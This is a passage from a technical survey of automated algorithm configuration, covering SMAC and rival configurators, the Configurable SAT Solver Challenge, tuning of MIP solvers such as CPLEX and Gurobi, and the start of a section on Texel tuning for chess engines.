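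The random configuration C comes next. SMAC first runs B on a fifth instance, which takes 7 seconds. It then draws the third instance for C, which takes 21 seconds where B took 8, and rejects C after that one run. The seven runs have taken 70 seconds. If the model took less time than that, the pass ends here and SMAC refits the forest with the new results. A has not been run and may never be, because f is now 7 seconds and a configuration that would almost certainly take about 9 has an expected improvement close to zero.

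### What the model contributes

To find out how much the model matters, Hutter and colleagues also built ROAR (random online aggressive racing), which is SMAC without the model. It picks every challenger at random and tests it with the same racing procedure.

They compared the two with FocusedILS, the genetic algorithm GGA, and TB-SPO, their earlier model-based method, which accepts only numerical parameters and one instance. The 17 test scenarios used three solvers: SAPS with 4 parameters, Spear with 26 and CPLEX with 76. Eleven scenarios allowed 30 minutes to tune SAPS or Spear for a single instance, and the other six allowed five hours to tune a solver for a set of instances. The captime was five seconds in every scenario. Each configurator ran 25 times per scenario, and the time SMAC spent on its model counted towards its time limit.

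SMAC was best or statistically tied for best in 16 of the 17 scenarios, and TB-SPO won the other, a single-instance SAPS scenario. The margins were often small. In the five single-instance Spear scenarios, the runner-up's configurations were only 1 to 2% slower. The table gives the median result for each of the six instance sets, as mean running time in seconds on new instances.

| Solver and instances | Default | SMAC | ROAR | GGA | FocusedILS |
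|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPS, quasigroups | 1.18 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| SAPS, graph colouring | 2.50 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Spear, quasigroups | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Spear, graph colouring | 1.62 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.17 | 1.18 |
| CPLEX, auctions (Regions100) | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| CPLEX, MIK | 4.87 | 1.20 | 2.81 | 3.42 | 2.71 |

ROAR, which races randomly chosen challengers, did nearly as well as SMAC on SAPS and Spear. On graph colouring, ROAR made SAPS 14 times faster than its default, and SMAC's model added only 2%. Good configurations are harder to find by chance among CPLEX's 76 parameters, and there SMAC's were about twice as fast as ROAR's. The model is therefore most useful when the configuration space is large.

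SMAC beat FocusedILS on SAPS for a different reason. It could use any value in a parameter's range, whereas FocusedILS needs a list of values. When Hutter and colleagues restricted SMAC to the same lists, its result for SAPS on graph colouring rose from 0.18 to 0.29 seconds, the same as that of FocusedILS. On the MIK instances, the restriction made almost no difference, and SMAC remained more than twice as fast as FocusedILS.

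### Early termination, and SMAC3

The captimes were short because the first version of SMAC had no adaptive capping, and an ordinary regression model cannot use the lower bound that a stopped run yields. In one attempt to tune CPLEX with a captime of 10,000 seconds, SMAC completed only 49 runs in two days. Fifteen of them reached the captime and three more took over 5,000 seconds each. These 18 runs used at least 95% of the available time, and all of them could safely have been stopped within 100 seconds. SMAC's final result on those instances was three times worse than that of ParamILS, although with a captime of 300 seconds it had been 1.28 times better. Later versions cut losing runs short. As *The Configurable SAT Solver Challenge (CSSC)* explains, they fit the model with methods from survival analysis, a branch of statistics that deals with patients who are still alive when a study ends.

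*SMAC3* (Lindauer, Eggensperger and colleagues, 2021) describes a Python package that extends the method mainly to machine learning. The package has four presets. One replaces the forest with a Gaussian process, a smoother model that suits problems with a few numerical parameters. Another searches over machine-learning algorithms together with their settings. A third saves time on neural networks by training many configurations briefly and continuing with the best. The fourth, for solvers, keeps the random forest, expected improvement on log running times and race against the incumbent from the 2011 design. SMAC3 can also distribute its work over many machines.

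### Statistical races and genetic algorithms

Manuel López-Ibáñez, Thomas Stützle and others developed irace (iterated racing) from F-Race. It draws candidates from a probability distribution over each parameter rather than starting with a complete list. After each race it shifts the distributions towards the survivors' values and starts another race with new candidates. Like F-Race, it drops a candidate only when a statistical test finds it significantly worse. This protects good configurations from unlucky runs, but poor ones get more runs than under SMAC's rule, which rejects a challenger as soon as it is behind. For this reason irace was for years better suited to programs that run for a fixed time and differ in the quality of their answers. In 2015 its developers still advised against using it to minimize running time, though later versions added a form of adaptive capping.

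GGA (gender-based genetic algorithm), which Ansótegui, Sellmann and Tierney published in 2009, randomly assigns each configuration to one of two groups. Only the fastest members of the competitive group reproduce, while GGA picks their partners from the other group at random, which keeps unusual parameter values in the population. The offspring combine their parents' values. GGA runs several competitors in parallel and stops the rest when the first ones finish, without measuring how long the others would have taken. GGA also has its own settings, including the population size and the number of instances per generation. A poor choice can leave time for only a few generations, when the search is still close to random sampling. An early comparison showed GGA well ahead of ParamILS, but according to Hutter and colleagues, ParamILS was run with capping switched off.

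### Configurators with guarantees

The convergence results for FocusedILS and SMAC give no guarantee for any finite budget. A more theoretical line of work then sought such guarantees. *Efficiency Through Procrastination* (Kleinberg, Leyton-Brown and Lucier, 2017) introduced Structured Procrastination, which finds a nearly optimal configuration with high probability within a known time. The method is named for the way it postpones hard runs until it has finished all the easier ones.

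Rare, extremely long runs make it difficult to guarantee anything about average running time. Suppose a solver finishes instantly on all but one in a million instances and needs a million seconds for that one. Its average is one second, but a configurator would have to try around a million instances to notice the problem. The guarantee therefore leaves out the slowest instances. A configuration is (ε, δ)-optimal if there is a time limit τ such that

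- it exceeds τ on at most a fraction δ of the instances, and
- its average time, with runs stopped at τ, is at most 1 + ε times the average of the best configuration.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any method needs a total time proportional to T·n/(ε²δ) to find such a configuration, where n is the number of configurations and T is the best one's average time. Halving both ε and δ multiplies the total time by eight.

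*LeapsAndBounds* (Weisz, György and Szepesvári, 2018) came closer to this bound with a simpler method. It starts with a low estimate of the best average time and runs every configuration just long enough to show whether it can match that estimate. If none can, it doubles the estimate and repeats. With 972 configurations, ε = δ = 0.2 and a 10% risk of failure, the basic version plans about 64,000 runs per configuration in its first round. A refined version stops earlier when running times vary little. The paper simulated the refined version on 972 configurations of MiniSat, using a table of running times that had taken 83 processor years to collect. It needed 934 processor days, or 369 if it could pause and resume runs. Structured Procrastination needed 1,850 days, or 1,169 with pausing, and chose the same configuration. The guarantee is that, with 90% probability, the chosen configuration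 is within 20% of the best of the 972, leaving out the slowest fifth of the instances.

Real solvers have far more than 972 configurations, so the methods draw a random sample. A sample of about 300 has a 95% chance of including one of the best 1%, but the same chance of including one of the best millionth requires about three million. Even the best 1% may not be good enough, since well-chosen defaults can be better than almost any random configuration. The next version, *Procrastinating with Confidence* (2019), replaced fixed numbers of runs with confidence bounds that tighten as results come in. It saves time on easy problems, as LeapsAndBounds does, and like Structured Procrastination it lets the user stop at any time with a valid guarantee.

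Changing the objective is another way to avoid the problem of rare long runs. In *Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration*, Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden (2023) maximize a utility that falls from 1 for an instant answer towards 0 as running time grows. In one of their examples, an answer after 60 seconds has a utility of ½, and an answer after t > 60 seconds has a utility of 30/t. If a run is stopped at 600 seconds, its utility is uncertain by at most 0.05, however long it would have taken, so the guarantee no longer has to leave out any instances.

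To find a configuration within 0.1 of the best utility among 1,000, with a 10% risk of failure, the simplest procedure still needs about 7,900 runs per configuration with a captime of 600 seconds, or 2,200 with a captime of 6,000 seconds. Graham and colleagues' own procedure, Utilitarian Procrastination, starts with very short captimes, doubles them only where necessary, and drops a configuration once the optimistic estimate of its utility falls below the pessimistic estimate for the leader. *Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration for Infinite Parameter Spaces* (Graham and Leyton-Brown, 2024) describes COUP, which always runs the configuration with the highest optimistic estimate. COUP also keeps adding random configurations, so it can search continuous parameters.

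As of 2023, Graham and colleagues knew of no study comparing a configurator with guarantees to a heuristic one such as SMAC. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that in the worst case SMAC, ParamILS, GGA and irace can all take arbitrarily longer than Structured Procrastination, whose guarantee rules out such delays. But this doesn't show that a user with a real solver and a weekend of computing time would get better settings from a method with a guarantee.

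### The Configurable SAT Solver Challenge

The yearly SAT Competition runs every solver at its defaults. In 2013 and 2014, the organizers of the Configurable SAT Solver Challenge instead ranked solvers by their performance after automated tuning for each workload. Developers submitted each solver with a list of its parameters and their allowed values, without knowing which workloads the organizers would use. Eleven solvers took part in 2013, one of them outside the ranking, and ten in 2014. The solvers had between 1 and 323 parameters.

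The organizers tuned each solver separately for each workload, with a captime of 300 seconds and PAR-10 as the objective. In 2013 they used ParamILS and SMAC, each with two days on five processor cores. In 2014 they added GGA and ran both SMAC and GGA with and without restricting numerical parameters to a list of values. They gave each of the five resulting approaches two days on four cores. This budget was meant to match what a user could do on a desktop computer over a weekend, though trying all five approaches takes 40 processor days per solver and workload. The two challenges used 2,250 and 2,880 processor days in total. For each solver and workload, the organizers took the configuration with the best score on the training instances and tested it on at least 250 new ones. They ranked solvers by how many of these new instances they solved and broke ties by average running time.

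The table compares each track's winner with the solver that led at default settings. The arrows show how tuning changed the number of unsolved test instances.

| Track | Instances | Winner | Its rank at defaults | Leader at defaults | Its final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 industrial | 1,208 | Lingeling, 136 → 115 | 4 | Riss3g, 122 → 117 | 2 |
| 2013 crafted | 702 | Clasp, 139 → 96 | 2 | Forl-nodrup, 135 → 98 | 2 |
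| 2013 random | 750 | Clasp, 261 → 250 | 6 | Simpsat, 254 → 254 | 5 |
| 2014 industrial | 906 | Lingeling, 119 → 107 | 2 | Minisat-HACK-999ED, 113 → 111 | 2 |
| 2014 crafted | 1,053 | Clasp, 211 → 102 | 5 | Lingeling, 115 → 109 | 2 |
| 2014 random | 750 | Clasp, 18 → 0 | 2 | DCCASat+march-rw, 2 → 0 | 2 |
| 2014 random, satisfiable only | 750 | ProbSAT, 284 → 4 | 4 | CSCCSat2014, 5 → 8 | 3 |

The solver that led with default settings won none of the seven tracks but came second in five. Some margins were only a few instances.

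The gains depended on how well the defaults suited the workload. Lingeling's developer had chosen its defaults using hardware verification problems, and on IBM's hardware instances Lingeling failed on 69 both before and after tuning. On artificial circuit problems in 2013, tuning cut its failures from 39 to 20. ProbSAT, a local-search solver with nine parameters, gained the most. On one set of 250 random formulas, it solved none with its defaults and all after tuning, in under two seconds on average. Tuning cut Clasp's failures from 81 to none on a chessboard placement problem but raised them from 87 to 93 on a set of sequence-design problems. When the organizers tried 100 random configurations of Clasp on both, about 20 beat the default on the chessboard problem and none beat it on the sequence-design problems.

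Having many parameters did not guarantee a large gain. DCCASat+march-rw has a single parameter, the share of time it gives to local search, and tuning made it at least four times faster on every workload. Searching a larger configuration space does take more time. On one set of random formulas, SMAC took nearly three hours to find any improvement for Clasp's 75 parameters, and Clasp was still getting faster when the two days ran out. With much less tuning time, DCCASat+march-rw would have won that track.

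Riss3gExt, an experimental extension of Riss3g, could not win a medal because its source code was closed. Its developer had added 68 parameters in a week, with little testing, and the program often crashed. The configurators counted each crash as a failure and found settings that mostly avoided crashes. With these settings, the solver left 82 industrial and 44 crafted instances unsolved in 2013, fewer than the official winners' 115 and 96. The developer later found a bug that made the solver report some satisfiable formulas as unsatisfiable, although the organizers had seen no wrong answer on test instances whose status they knew.

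The challenge also made it possible to compare configurators. Using SMAC alone would have given about the same results as choosing the best of the five approaches. ParamILS was slightly behind, with average PAR-10 scores up to 1.8 times worse, depending on the solver. GGA did as well as the others on solvers with very few parameters, but its score for Lingeling was 30 times worse, even though one of GGA's authors had chosen the configurator's settings for the challenge.

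Much of the advantage from tuning disappeared when solvers had more time. The organizers repeated the 2014 industrial tests with the SAT Competition's time limit of 5,000 seconds, keeping the configurations they had tuned with a 300-second limit. All six solvers still improved, but Lingeling's failures fell only from 82 to 78, and the solvers ranked in the same order as with their default settings. Clasp, which was third in the official results, came last.

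## Tuning integer programming solvers, and the vendors' own tools

Commercial MIP solvers are a harder test for automated tuning than most research programs, because their vendors already put a lot of work into the defaults. *Automated Configuration of Mixed Integer Programming Solvers* (Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, 2010) used ParamILS to tune two commercial solvers, CPLEX and Gurobi, and an open-source one, lpsolve. Tuning made CPLEX 2 to 52 times faster, depending on the workload, and Gurobi at most 2.3 times faster.

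### What a MIP solver exposes

The 221-page parameter manual of CPLEX 12.1 described 135 parameters that affect the search. Hutter and colleagues selected 76 that a user can change without changing the problem. Twelve control preprocessing, which simplifies the problem before the search starts. Seventeen set the search strategy, including the choice of branching variable, and eleven set how hard the solver looks for each type of cut. Sixteen belong to the two algorithms that solve the relaxations, nine are numerical limits, and the other eleven affect various parts of the program.

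Of the 76 parameters, 51 offer a choice between options and only 25 are numbers. A typical choice is the branching rule. AMPL's *CPLEX Top10 Parameters* says that CPLEX can branch on the variable closest to a whole number or the one furthest from it, estimate each variable's effect from earlier branchings, or use strong branching, which tries out several variables before choosing one. Strong branching usually gives a smaller tree but takes more time at each step, so the best choice depends on the problem. Like most CPLEX parameters, the branching rule also has an automatic option, which leaves the decision to the program. A configurator that picks strong branching for a workload replaces this automatic choice with a fixed one.

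The other two solvers had smaller configuration spaces. Gurobi 2.0.1 had 25 usable parameters and 3.84 × 10¹⁴ configurations, and lpsolve had 47 parameters, 40 of them on-off switches, and 1.22 × 10¹⁵ configurations. An earlier tool, STOP, also tuned MIP solvers, but according to the slides for the 2010 study *Automated Configuration of MIP solvers*, it covered only ten CPLEX parameters and worked on one instance at a time.

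Some combinations of settings made Gurobi and lpsolve, but not CPLEX, crash or return wrong answers. To find the cause, Hutter and colleagues took a failing configuration and reset its parameters to their defaults one at a time, keeping each reset if the failure persisted. This left a minimal set of settings that together caused the failure, and they excluded that combination from ParamILS's search. They also sent the results to the developers as bug reports, which helped fix two bugs in Gurobi.

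### The 2010 results

The study used seven sets of instances, half of each for tuning and half for testing. For each solver and set, Hutter and colleagues ran ten copies of FocusedILS for two processor days each, with a captime of 300 seconds and PAR-10 as the objective, and kept the configuration with the best score on the tuning instances. Only CPLEX could solve the machine-job assignment problems, which have quadratic constraints, so there were 19 combinations of solver and set. Tuning them took 380 processor days in total.

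The table shows average times in seconds before and after tuning. The averages cover the test instances that both configurations solved within 24 hours.

| Set | Instances | CPLEX | Gurobi | lpsolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife corridors (CORLAT) | 2,000 | 851 → 16.3 (52×) | 104 → 44.5 (2.3×) | 7,916 → 229 (35×) |
| Auctions, large (Regions200) | 2,000 | 59.8 → 11.6 (5.2×) | 56.6 → 40.2 (1.4×) | 19,000 → 124 (153×) |
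| Lot sizing (CLS) | 100 | 47.7 → 12.1 (3.9×) | 58.9 → 47.2 (1.25×) | 39,300 → 1,440 (27×) |
| Knapsack (MIK) | 120 | 4.87 → 1.61 (3.0×) | 2.70 → 2.26 (1.2×) | no gain |
| Shift scheduling (MASS) | 100 | 525 → 214 (2.5×) | 493 → 281 (1.75×) | no gain |
| Auctions, small (Regions100) | 2,000 | 0.74 → 0.35 (2.1×) | 2.17 → 1.27 (1.7×) | 9.52 → 1.71 (5.6×) |
| Machine-job assignment (MJA) | 343 | 3.40 → 1.72 (2.0×) | – | – |

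The 52-fold speedup is an outlier. The median speedup is 3.0 for CPLEX and about 1.6 for Gurobi. CPLEX's defaults happened to perform poorly on the wildlife problems, which come from planning a corridor for grizzly bears in the Northern Rockies. Gurobi's defaults were already about eight times faster than CPLEX's on these problems, so a user who could choose between the two products gained a factor of about 6 from tuning CPLEX, rather than 52.

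ParamILS failed to improve lpsolve on the knapsack and shift-scheduling sets because none of the thousands of lpsolve runs solved any instance within 300 seconds, so it returned the defaults. Gurobi's small gain on the knapsack set was partly bad luck. The speedup was 2.17 on the tuning instances, and one hard test instance caused most of the difference between the tuning and test results.

Tuning did not make up for lpsolve's weaker algorithms. On lot sizing, tuned lpsolve still failed on 42% of the test instances, down from 86%, even with 24 hours per instance. CPLEX at its default settings solved all of them in an average of 48 seconds. On the large auctions, lpsolve was still only about half as fast as untuned CPLEX after the 153-fold speedup.

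Tuning saves time overall only if a user has enough instances to solve. The search takes twenty processor days, or about 1.7 million seconds. Tuning CPLEX for the wildlife problems saves 835 seconds per instance, so it makes up the search time after about 2,100 instances. For the small auctions it saves 0.39 seconds per instance, so it needs about 4.4 million. ParamILS usually found good configurations early, so a shorter search would lower both numbers.

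### Tuning for better answers in ten seconds

Many users can't wait for a proof that a solution is optimal and want the best answer available within a fixed time. The usual measure is the optimality gap, the difference between the best solution found and the bound the solver has proved. In the first section's example, the solver had a solution worth 19 and the relaxation gave an upper bound of 21, so the gap is (21 − 19)/19, or about 10.5%.

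Hutter and colleagues also tuned the three solvers for the smallest gap after ten seconds, using the five sets with the longest running times. They ranked configurations first by the number of instances for which the solver found a feasible solution, one that satisfies all the constraints, and used the average gap only to break ties. Each of the ten ParamILS runs had five processor hours.

Tuning helped in 14 of 15 cases. On the wildlife problems, CPLEX's default settings found no solution within ten seconds for 28% of the test instances, and tuning reduced this to 1%. On the knapsack problems, tuning reduced CPLEX's average gap from 0.15% to 0.02% and lpsolve's from 652% to 14%. The shift-scheduling problems, with about 82,000 variables each, were again the hardest. Tuning reduced the share for which CPLEX found no solution only from 88% to 86%, and lpsolve found no solution to any of them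 under any configuration.

### The comparison with CPLEX's own tool

CPLEX had included a tuning tool since version 11, released in November 2007. The tool's code is secret, but its output showed that it ran the default configuration on every instance, then tried a few ready-made configurations, such as "no cuts" and "easy", and returned the best. ParamILS, by contrast, could reach any of the 10⁴⁷ configurations.

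Hutter and colleagues gave the tool up to two processor days per set. They then ran ten new copies of ParamILS, first with the same total time as the tool used and then with two days each. The table gives average times on the test instances.

| Set | Tool's running time | Default (s) | CPLEX tool (s) | ParamILS, same total time (s) | ParamILS, 20 days (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife corridors | 48 h (limit) | 851 | 851 | 161 | 18.2 |
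| Auctions, large | 48 h (limit) | 59.8 | 59.8 | 14.2 | 11.9 |
| Lot sizing | 29 h | 48.4 | 48.4 | 15.1 | 10.1 |
| Knapsack | 10 h | 4.87 | 3.56 | 1.46 | 0.98 |
| Shift scheduling | 8 h | 525 | 426 | 627 | 479 |
| Auctions, small | 52 min | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Machine-job assignment | 38 min | 3.40 | 3.18 | 2.71 | 1.64 |

The tool's best result was a speedup of 1.37, on the knapsack problems. On the wildlife problems it returned the defaults, but this is little evidence against its ready-made configurations, because it can hardly have tried any. At the default's average of 851 seconds, running the 1,000 tuning instances once takes nearly ten days, and the tool had two. It also allowed each run up to 10,000 seconds, compared with 300 for ParamILS. With the same total time as the tool, ParamILS achieved a speedup of 5.3 on this set. The much larger speedup required ten times as much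 computing.

ParamILS lost only on shift scheduling, where it had just 50 instances to tune on. As the search continued, its configurations improved on those instances but got worse on new ones, which is called overtuning. The results were also unstable, since the first ten ParamILS runs cut the average time from 525 to 214 seconds, while the second ten, with the same budget, only cut it to 479. Hutter and colleagues recommend tuning on about 1,000 instances, far more than many users have.

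### How the vendors' tools work now

The tuning tools of CPLEX, Gurobi, Xpress and COPT all start from a baseline configuration and one or more models. They run the solver under other settings and report the ones that did better. The user can fix some parameters in advance and limit the time for each run and for the whole search.

Gurobi's *Parameter Tuning Tool* describes an example run on a small problem called misc07, with the search limited to two minutes. To set a baseline, the tool first solves the problem with three different random seeds, taking 0.97, 0.80 and 1.39 seconds, a total of 3.16. One candidate, with more aggressive preprocessing, takes 2.00 and 1.23 seconds on the first two seeds. Its total of 3.23 seconds already exceeds the baseline's, so the tool skips the third run, by the same reasoning as ParamILS's adaptive capping. The next candidate allows only one round of cuts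 and averages 0.98 seconds against the baseline's 1.05, which the tool records as an improvement. After 36 candidates, the best configuration keeps the limit of one round of cuts, also switches off one of the solver's heuristics, and averages 0.76 seconds.

The difference of 0.07 seconds in this example could easily be chance, because it was measured over three seeds and the baseline's own times ranged from 0.80 to 1.39 seconds. Gurobi warns that subtle changes to a search have produced hundredfold swings in running time, and that such effects will typically still heavily influence the tool's result. The company presents the tool as a source of suggestions for further testing.

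The tools deal with this problem in similar ways. Gurobi varies the random seed, while the others reorder the rows and columns of the model, which leaves the solutions unchanged but changes the solver's search path. FICO, which makes Xpress, recommends the reordering as protection against settings that do well by chance. According to AIMMS's *Tuning Repeater*, CPLEX defaults to one repetition, and the repetition option works only when tuning a single model.

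| | CPLEX | Gurobi | Xpress | COPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | ready-made configurations, in the 2010 tests | rule undisclosed; users can restrict parameters and values | lists of settings, which users can export or replace | greedy or broader search; rule undisclosed |
| Repeated runs | reordered copies of a single model | three random seeds by default | reordered copies | reordered copies |
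| If runs don't finish | – | compares gaps, unless told otherwise | the user can choose another target | compares gaps, unless told otherwise |
| Output | changed settings | best result for each number of changed parameters | settings and detailed logs | numbered results, which users can save as parameter files |

Gurobi's tuning tool reports the best configuration with one changed parameter, the best with two, and so on, but leaves out a longer list of changes if a shorter one did as well. This helps the user avoid needless changes and decide whether, for example, a third change is worth the small extra gain. The tool can also save every configuration it has tried, so that a later search doesn't repeat them.

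CPLEX lets the user limit the tuning search in ticks, a count of the work done, instead of by time. Running times vary slightly even on the same machine, so two searches limited by time can return different settings. With a limit in ticks, the tuning process is deterministic, according to AIMMS's *Tuning Time Limit Deterministic*. This doesn't make the settings any more likely to work well on new instances.

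FICO, which makes Xpress, discloses the most about the candidate settings its tuner tries. It provides several ready-made lists of parameter values, including one for problems where the work at the root of the search tree matters most, one for the rest of the tree and one for finding good solutions quickly. The tuner evaluates the settings on the list and tries to combine them. Users can write the list to a file, edit it and load it again. COPT, another commercial solver, also accepts a file of values to try. COPT's greedy search stops after a limited number of trials, while its broader search tests more combinations and takes longer. The Gurobi and COPT manuals don't explain how the tuner generates the next candidate or how often the settings it finds help on other instances.

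In 2024, an independent comparison on synthetic radio-frequency assignment problems included version 8.1 of Gurobi's tool, along with SMAC and a configurator called OAT. Gurobi's tool returned the defaults in about half of its runs. In the other half it returned settings that did badly on new instances, so on average its choices were worse than the defaults. The comparison covered only one type of problem and used an old version of the tool, which may do better in its more common use, tuning for a single model that someone has to solve again with slightly different data. Gurobi's *What is parameter tuning* recommends tuning mainly to users who solve many instances of the same type of model.

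### Hydra-MIP: several configurations and a rule for choosing

A single configuration is a compromise if the workload is mixed. In *Hydra-MIP*, Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011) instead built a portfolio of CPLEX configurations, with a rule that picks one for each instance.

The first round tunes CPLEX for the whole workload in the usual way. In later rounds, the configurator scores a candidate by how much it would improve the portfolio. For example, the current portfolio might need 10 seconds for one instance and 200 for another, while candidate A takes 8 and 190 seconds and candidate B takes 500 and 20. A has the better average, 99 seconds against 260. But using B for only the second instance lowers the portfolio's average to 15 seconds, while adding A lowers it only to 99, so Hydra adds B. Each round runs ParamILS 25 times for two days and adds the four most promising configurations, so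 five rounds produce up to 20.

To choose a configuration for an instance, Hydra-MIP first computes 139 numbers that describe the instance. Some give its size and structure, and 42 come from a trial run of CPLEX that lasts at most five seconds. For every pair of configurations, a forest of 99 decision trees uses these numbers to predict which one will be faster, so 20 configurations require 190 forests. Hydra-MIP then solves the instance with the configuration that is predicted to be faster in the most pairs. Training weights each instance by the difference between the two configurations' running times, so the forests learn above all to avoid choices that lose a lot of time. If one configuration takes 10 seconds and the other 12, the instance gets a weight of 2, but if the other takes 3,000 seconds, the weight is 2,990.

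Xu and colleagues tested this on four mixed sets, tuning 74 of the 76 parameters from the 2010 study. The table gives average times on the test instances. For the column of hand-built portfolios, Xu and colleagues combined configurations already tuned for parts of the workload, using the same kind of selection rule.

| Set | Default (s) | One tuned configuration (s) | Hydra-MIP (s) | Hand-built portfolio (s) | Hydra-MIP's cost (processor days) |
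|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife corridors and auctions | 424 | 134 | 48 | 39 | 356 |
| The same plus woodpecker conservation | 406 | 151 | 112 | 99 | 422 |
| Easy instances from many sources | 3.77 | 2.13 | 1.17 | 2.00 | 263 |
| Five sets from the 2010 study | 156 | 126 | 62 | 48 | 269 |

Hydra-MIP was 2.5 to 8.8 times faster than the default and 1.35 to 2.8 times faster than a single tuned configuration. CPLEX's own tuning tool found no configuration better than the default on any of the four sets.

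Hand-built portfolios were slightly faster than Hydra-MIP on the three sets in which Xu and colleagues had mixed instances from known sources. A company that knows it has a routing problem and a scheduling problem can tune for each separately. Hydra-MIP is more useful where nobody knows the groups, as with the easy instances. There it beat a portfolio of configurations from ISAC, an earlier method that groups instances by similarity and tunes for each group. Even a perfect choice among ISAC's configurations would have averaged 1.81 seconds. But the test had only 92 instances, most of which CPLEX already solved in seconds, and the search took 263 processor days, so it would take millions of such instances to save as much time as the search used.

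Progress stopped after three rounds on the set with the woodpecker problems. A candidate that doesn't beat the portfolio on any instance adds nothing to it, no matter how close it comes, so ParamILS had no information about which direction to search in.

### Instances too large for ordinary tuning

The same lack of information makes it hard to tune for large industrial problems, where every run may reach the captime. *MPILS* (Himmich, Er Raqabi and colleagues, 2022) reduces the number of runs with a local search. The search starts from a small pool of parameters, adds promising ones as it goes, and uses statistics from earlier runs to rule out unpromising combinations. The paper tests this method with CPLEX on public instances and a large industrial problem.

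OAT, an open-source configurator from the optimization company OPTANO, gets more information out of runs that don't finish. It builds on the genetic algorithm GGA and compares two configurations by four criteria in order. The better one

1. finds feasible solutions for more instances,
2. has fewer timeouts,
3. has a smaller average gap on the runs that timed out, or
4. has a lower average running time.

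OAT moves to the next criterion only if the two are tied. Feasibility comes first because companies would rather have a usable plan for every instance than optimal plans for a few and none for the rest.

OAT also stops a configuration once it can no longer be the best. Suppose two configurations have found feasible solutions for all five instances. The first has solved four and is still working on the fifth, and the second has already timed out on two. OAT stops the second because the first will have at most one timeout. On the frequency assignment problems, this rule cut search time almost in half without making the resulting configurations worse. Combining it with the four criteria made the search faster still, but the configurations then showed signs of overtuning.

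Neither measure is enough for the largest problems. An OPTANO customer planned its production and delivery network with a model of over 470,000 variables, which Gurobi could not solve to optimality even in days. Only three instances of the model existed, and the developers made a smaller version of each by fixing some decisions, such as which demands to serve and which machines to use for them. OAT tuned Gurobi on the smaller versions with a captime of 30 seconds, and the developers then tested the settings on the full instances with ten random seeds each.

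With the defaults, two of the 30 runs took almost eight hours to find any solution. With the settings tuned on all three small copies, the slowest run took four minutes. To imitate the arrival of a new instance, the developers also tuned on two of the small copies and tested on the full version of the third instance. The slowest of those runs took nine minutes. The customer now uses the tuned solver. Three instances of one model can't show how often the approach works. There is also no general method for shrinking a model this way, so it takes someone who understands the model.

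### MindOpt Adapter and the MIPLIB ranking

MIPLIB 2017 is a public collection of integer programs with a benchmark set of 240 instances, which Hans Mittelmann of Arizona State University uses for a widely followed comparison of solvers. In December 2023 his table did not include CPLEX, and Gurobi led by solving 229 instances within two hours each. *MindOpt Adapter for CPLEX Benchmarking Performance Analysis* (2023) then reported how CPLEX performed with better settings. The Adapter automatically chooses a configuration for each problem, and its developers ran it with CPLEX 12.9, released in 2019, on a computer like Mittelmann's.

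| Solver | Solved of 240 | Shifted geometric mean (s) |
|---|---|---|
| CPLEX 12.9 with MindOpt Adapter | 232 | 59.6 |
| Gurobi | 229 | 72.1 |
| CPLEX 12.9, default | 214 | 163 |
| COPT | 212 | 126 |

The settings made CPLEX 2.7 times faster on this measure, which is more than the factor of 2.3 between default CPLEX and Gurobi. CPLEX with the Adapter also solved all 45 problems in a "slightly pathological" set, compared with 40 for the default, and recognized 31 of 32 infeasible problems, compared with 26.

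A customer with a new problem could not count on such gains. The developers tuned on an internal collection that included MIPLIB 2017, and the paper lists the chosen settings separately for each instance, including the number of processor threads. The other solvers had no comparable tuning for individual instances. One problem also needed a special starting point, though without that problem the Adapter would still have solved 231. Some of the timings are odd. On one instance the chosen settings took 188 seconds and the defaults 5.5, and on another the paper lists no changed settings but reports 0.13 seconds against 4.53. The paper doesn't describe how the developers found the settings or how much computing this took.

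The result does show that the 2019 code could solve at least 17 more of these instances than it did with its default settings. A ranking of solvers run with default settings therefore reflects both the quality of the algorithms and how well the defaults fit the test set. When two solvers are less than a factor of three apart, settings alone could explain their order. Vendors can also change the order deliberately by tuning for the benchmark set, which is public and fixed. The MindOpt paper calls such tuning common practice among commercial solver teams over the previous decade and suggests that CPLEX looked weak partly because IBM had mostly not taken part.

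To separate the two effects, a benchmark would have to tune every solver with the same budget and then test it on new instances, as the Configurable SAT Solver Challenge did for SAT. IBM's licence for CPLEX 12.9, as quoted in the MindOpt paper, helps a little by allowing users to publish benchmark results only if they disclose their complete method, including configuration files, and follow IBM's published advice on performance tuning.

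## Texel tuning: fitting a chess evaluation to game results

A solver configurator tests each configuration by running the solver with it. The equivalent for a chess engine is to play a match, but detecting a difference of 2 Elo takes about 33,000 games, so testing 400 scoring weights one at a time would take more than 13 million. Texel tuning instead uses games the engine has already played, adjusting the weights until the engine's scores predict the results as accurately as possible. Peter Österlund reported in *Texel's Tuning Method* (2014) that his engine, Texel, gained almost 100 Elo within weeks from tuning its default weights this way.

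### The evaluation as a weighted sum

The traditional chess evaluation, a sum of weighted features, can be written as

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_M f_M,

where each f is a feature and each w its weight, usually in hundredths of a pawn (centipawns). Deep Thought, a chess computer of the late 1980s, had about 100 such weights, according to Nowatzyk's *Eval Tuning in Deep Thought* (2000). Later engines often have more, because they use piece-square tables, which hold a separate value for each type of piece on each square, and because many weights have one value for the middlegame and another for the endgame. In early 2014, Texel had about 400 weights and Stockfish about 1,200.

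### Österlund's procedure

1. Collect about 64,000 games between recent versions of the engine, played with one second per side plus 0.08 seconds per move. Österlund already had these games from testing earlier changes.
2. Extract the positions, leaving out those from the opening book and those where the engine had found a forced mate. This gives about 8.8 million positions, or 140 per game.
3. Run a short capture search, known as a quiescence search, on each position and record the score q from White's point of view.
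4. Convert q into an expected result with a logistic curve.
5. Compare the expected results with the real ones, and change the weights to reduce the average squared error.

The capture search is needed because the weighted sum is misleading in the middle of an exchange. If White's queen has just taken a defended knight, a count of the pieces shows White a knight ahead, even though Black is about to take the queen. The capture search plays out such exchanges and scores the quiet position at the end.

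The curve and the error are

σ(q) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Kq/400)) and E = (1/N) · Σ (Rᵢ − σ(qᵢ))²,

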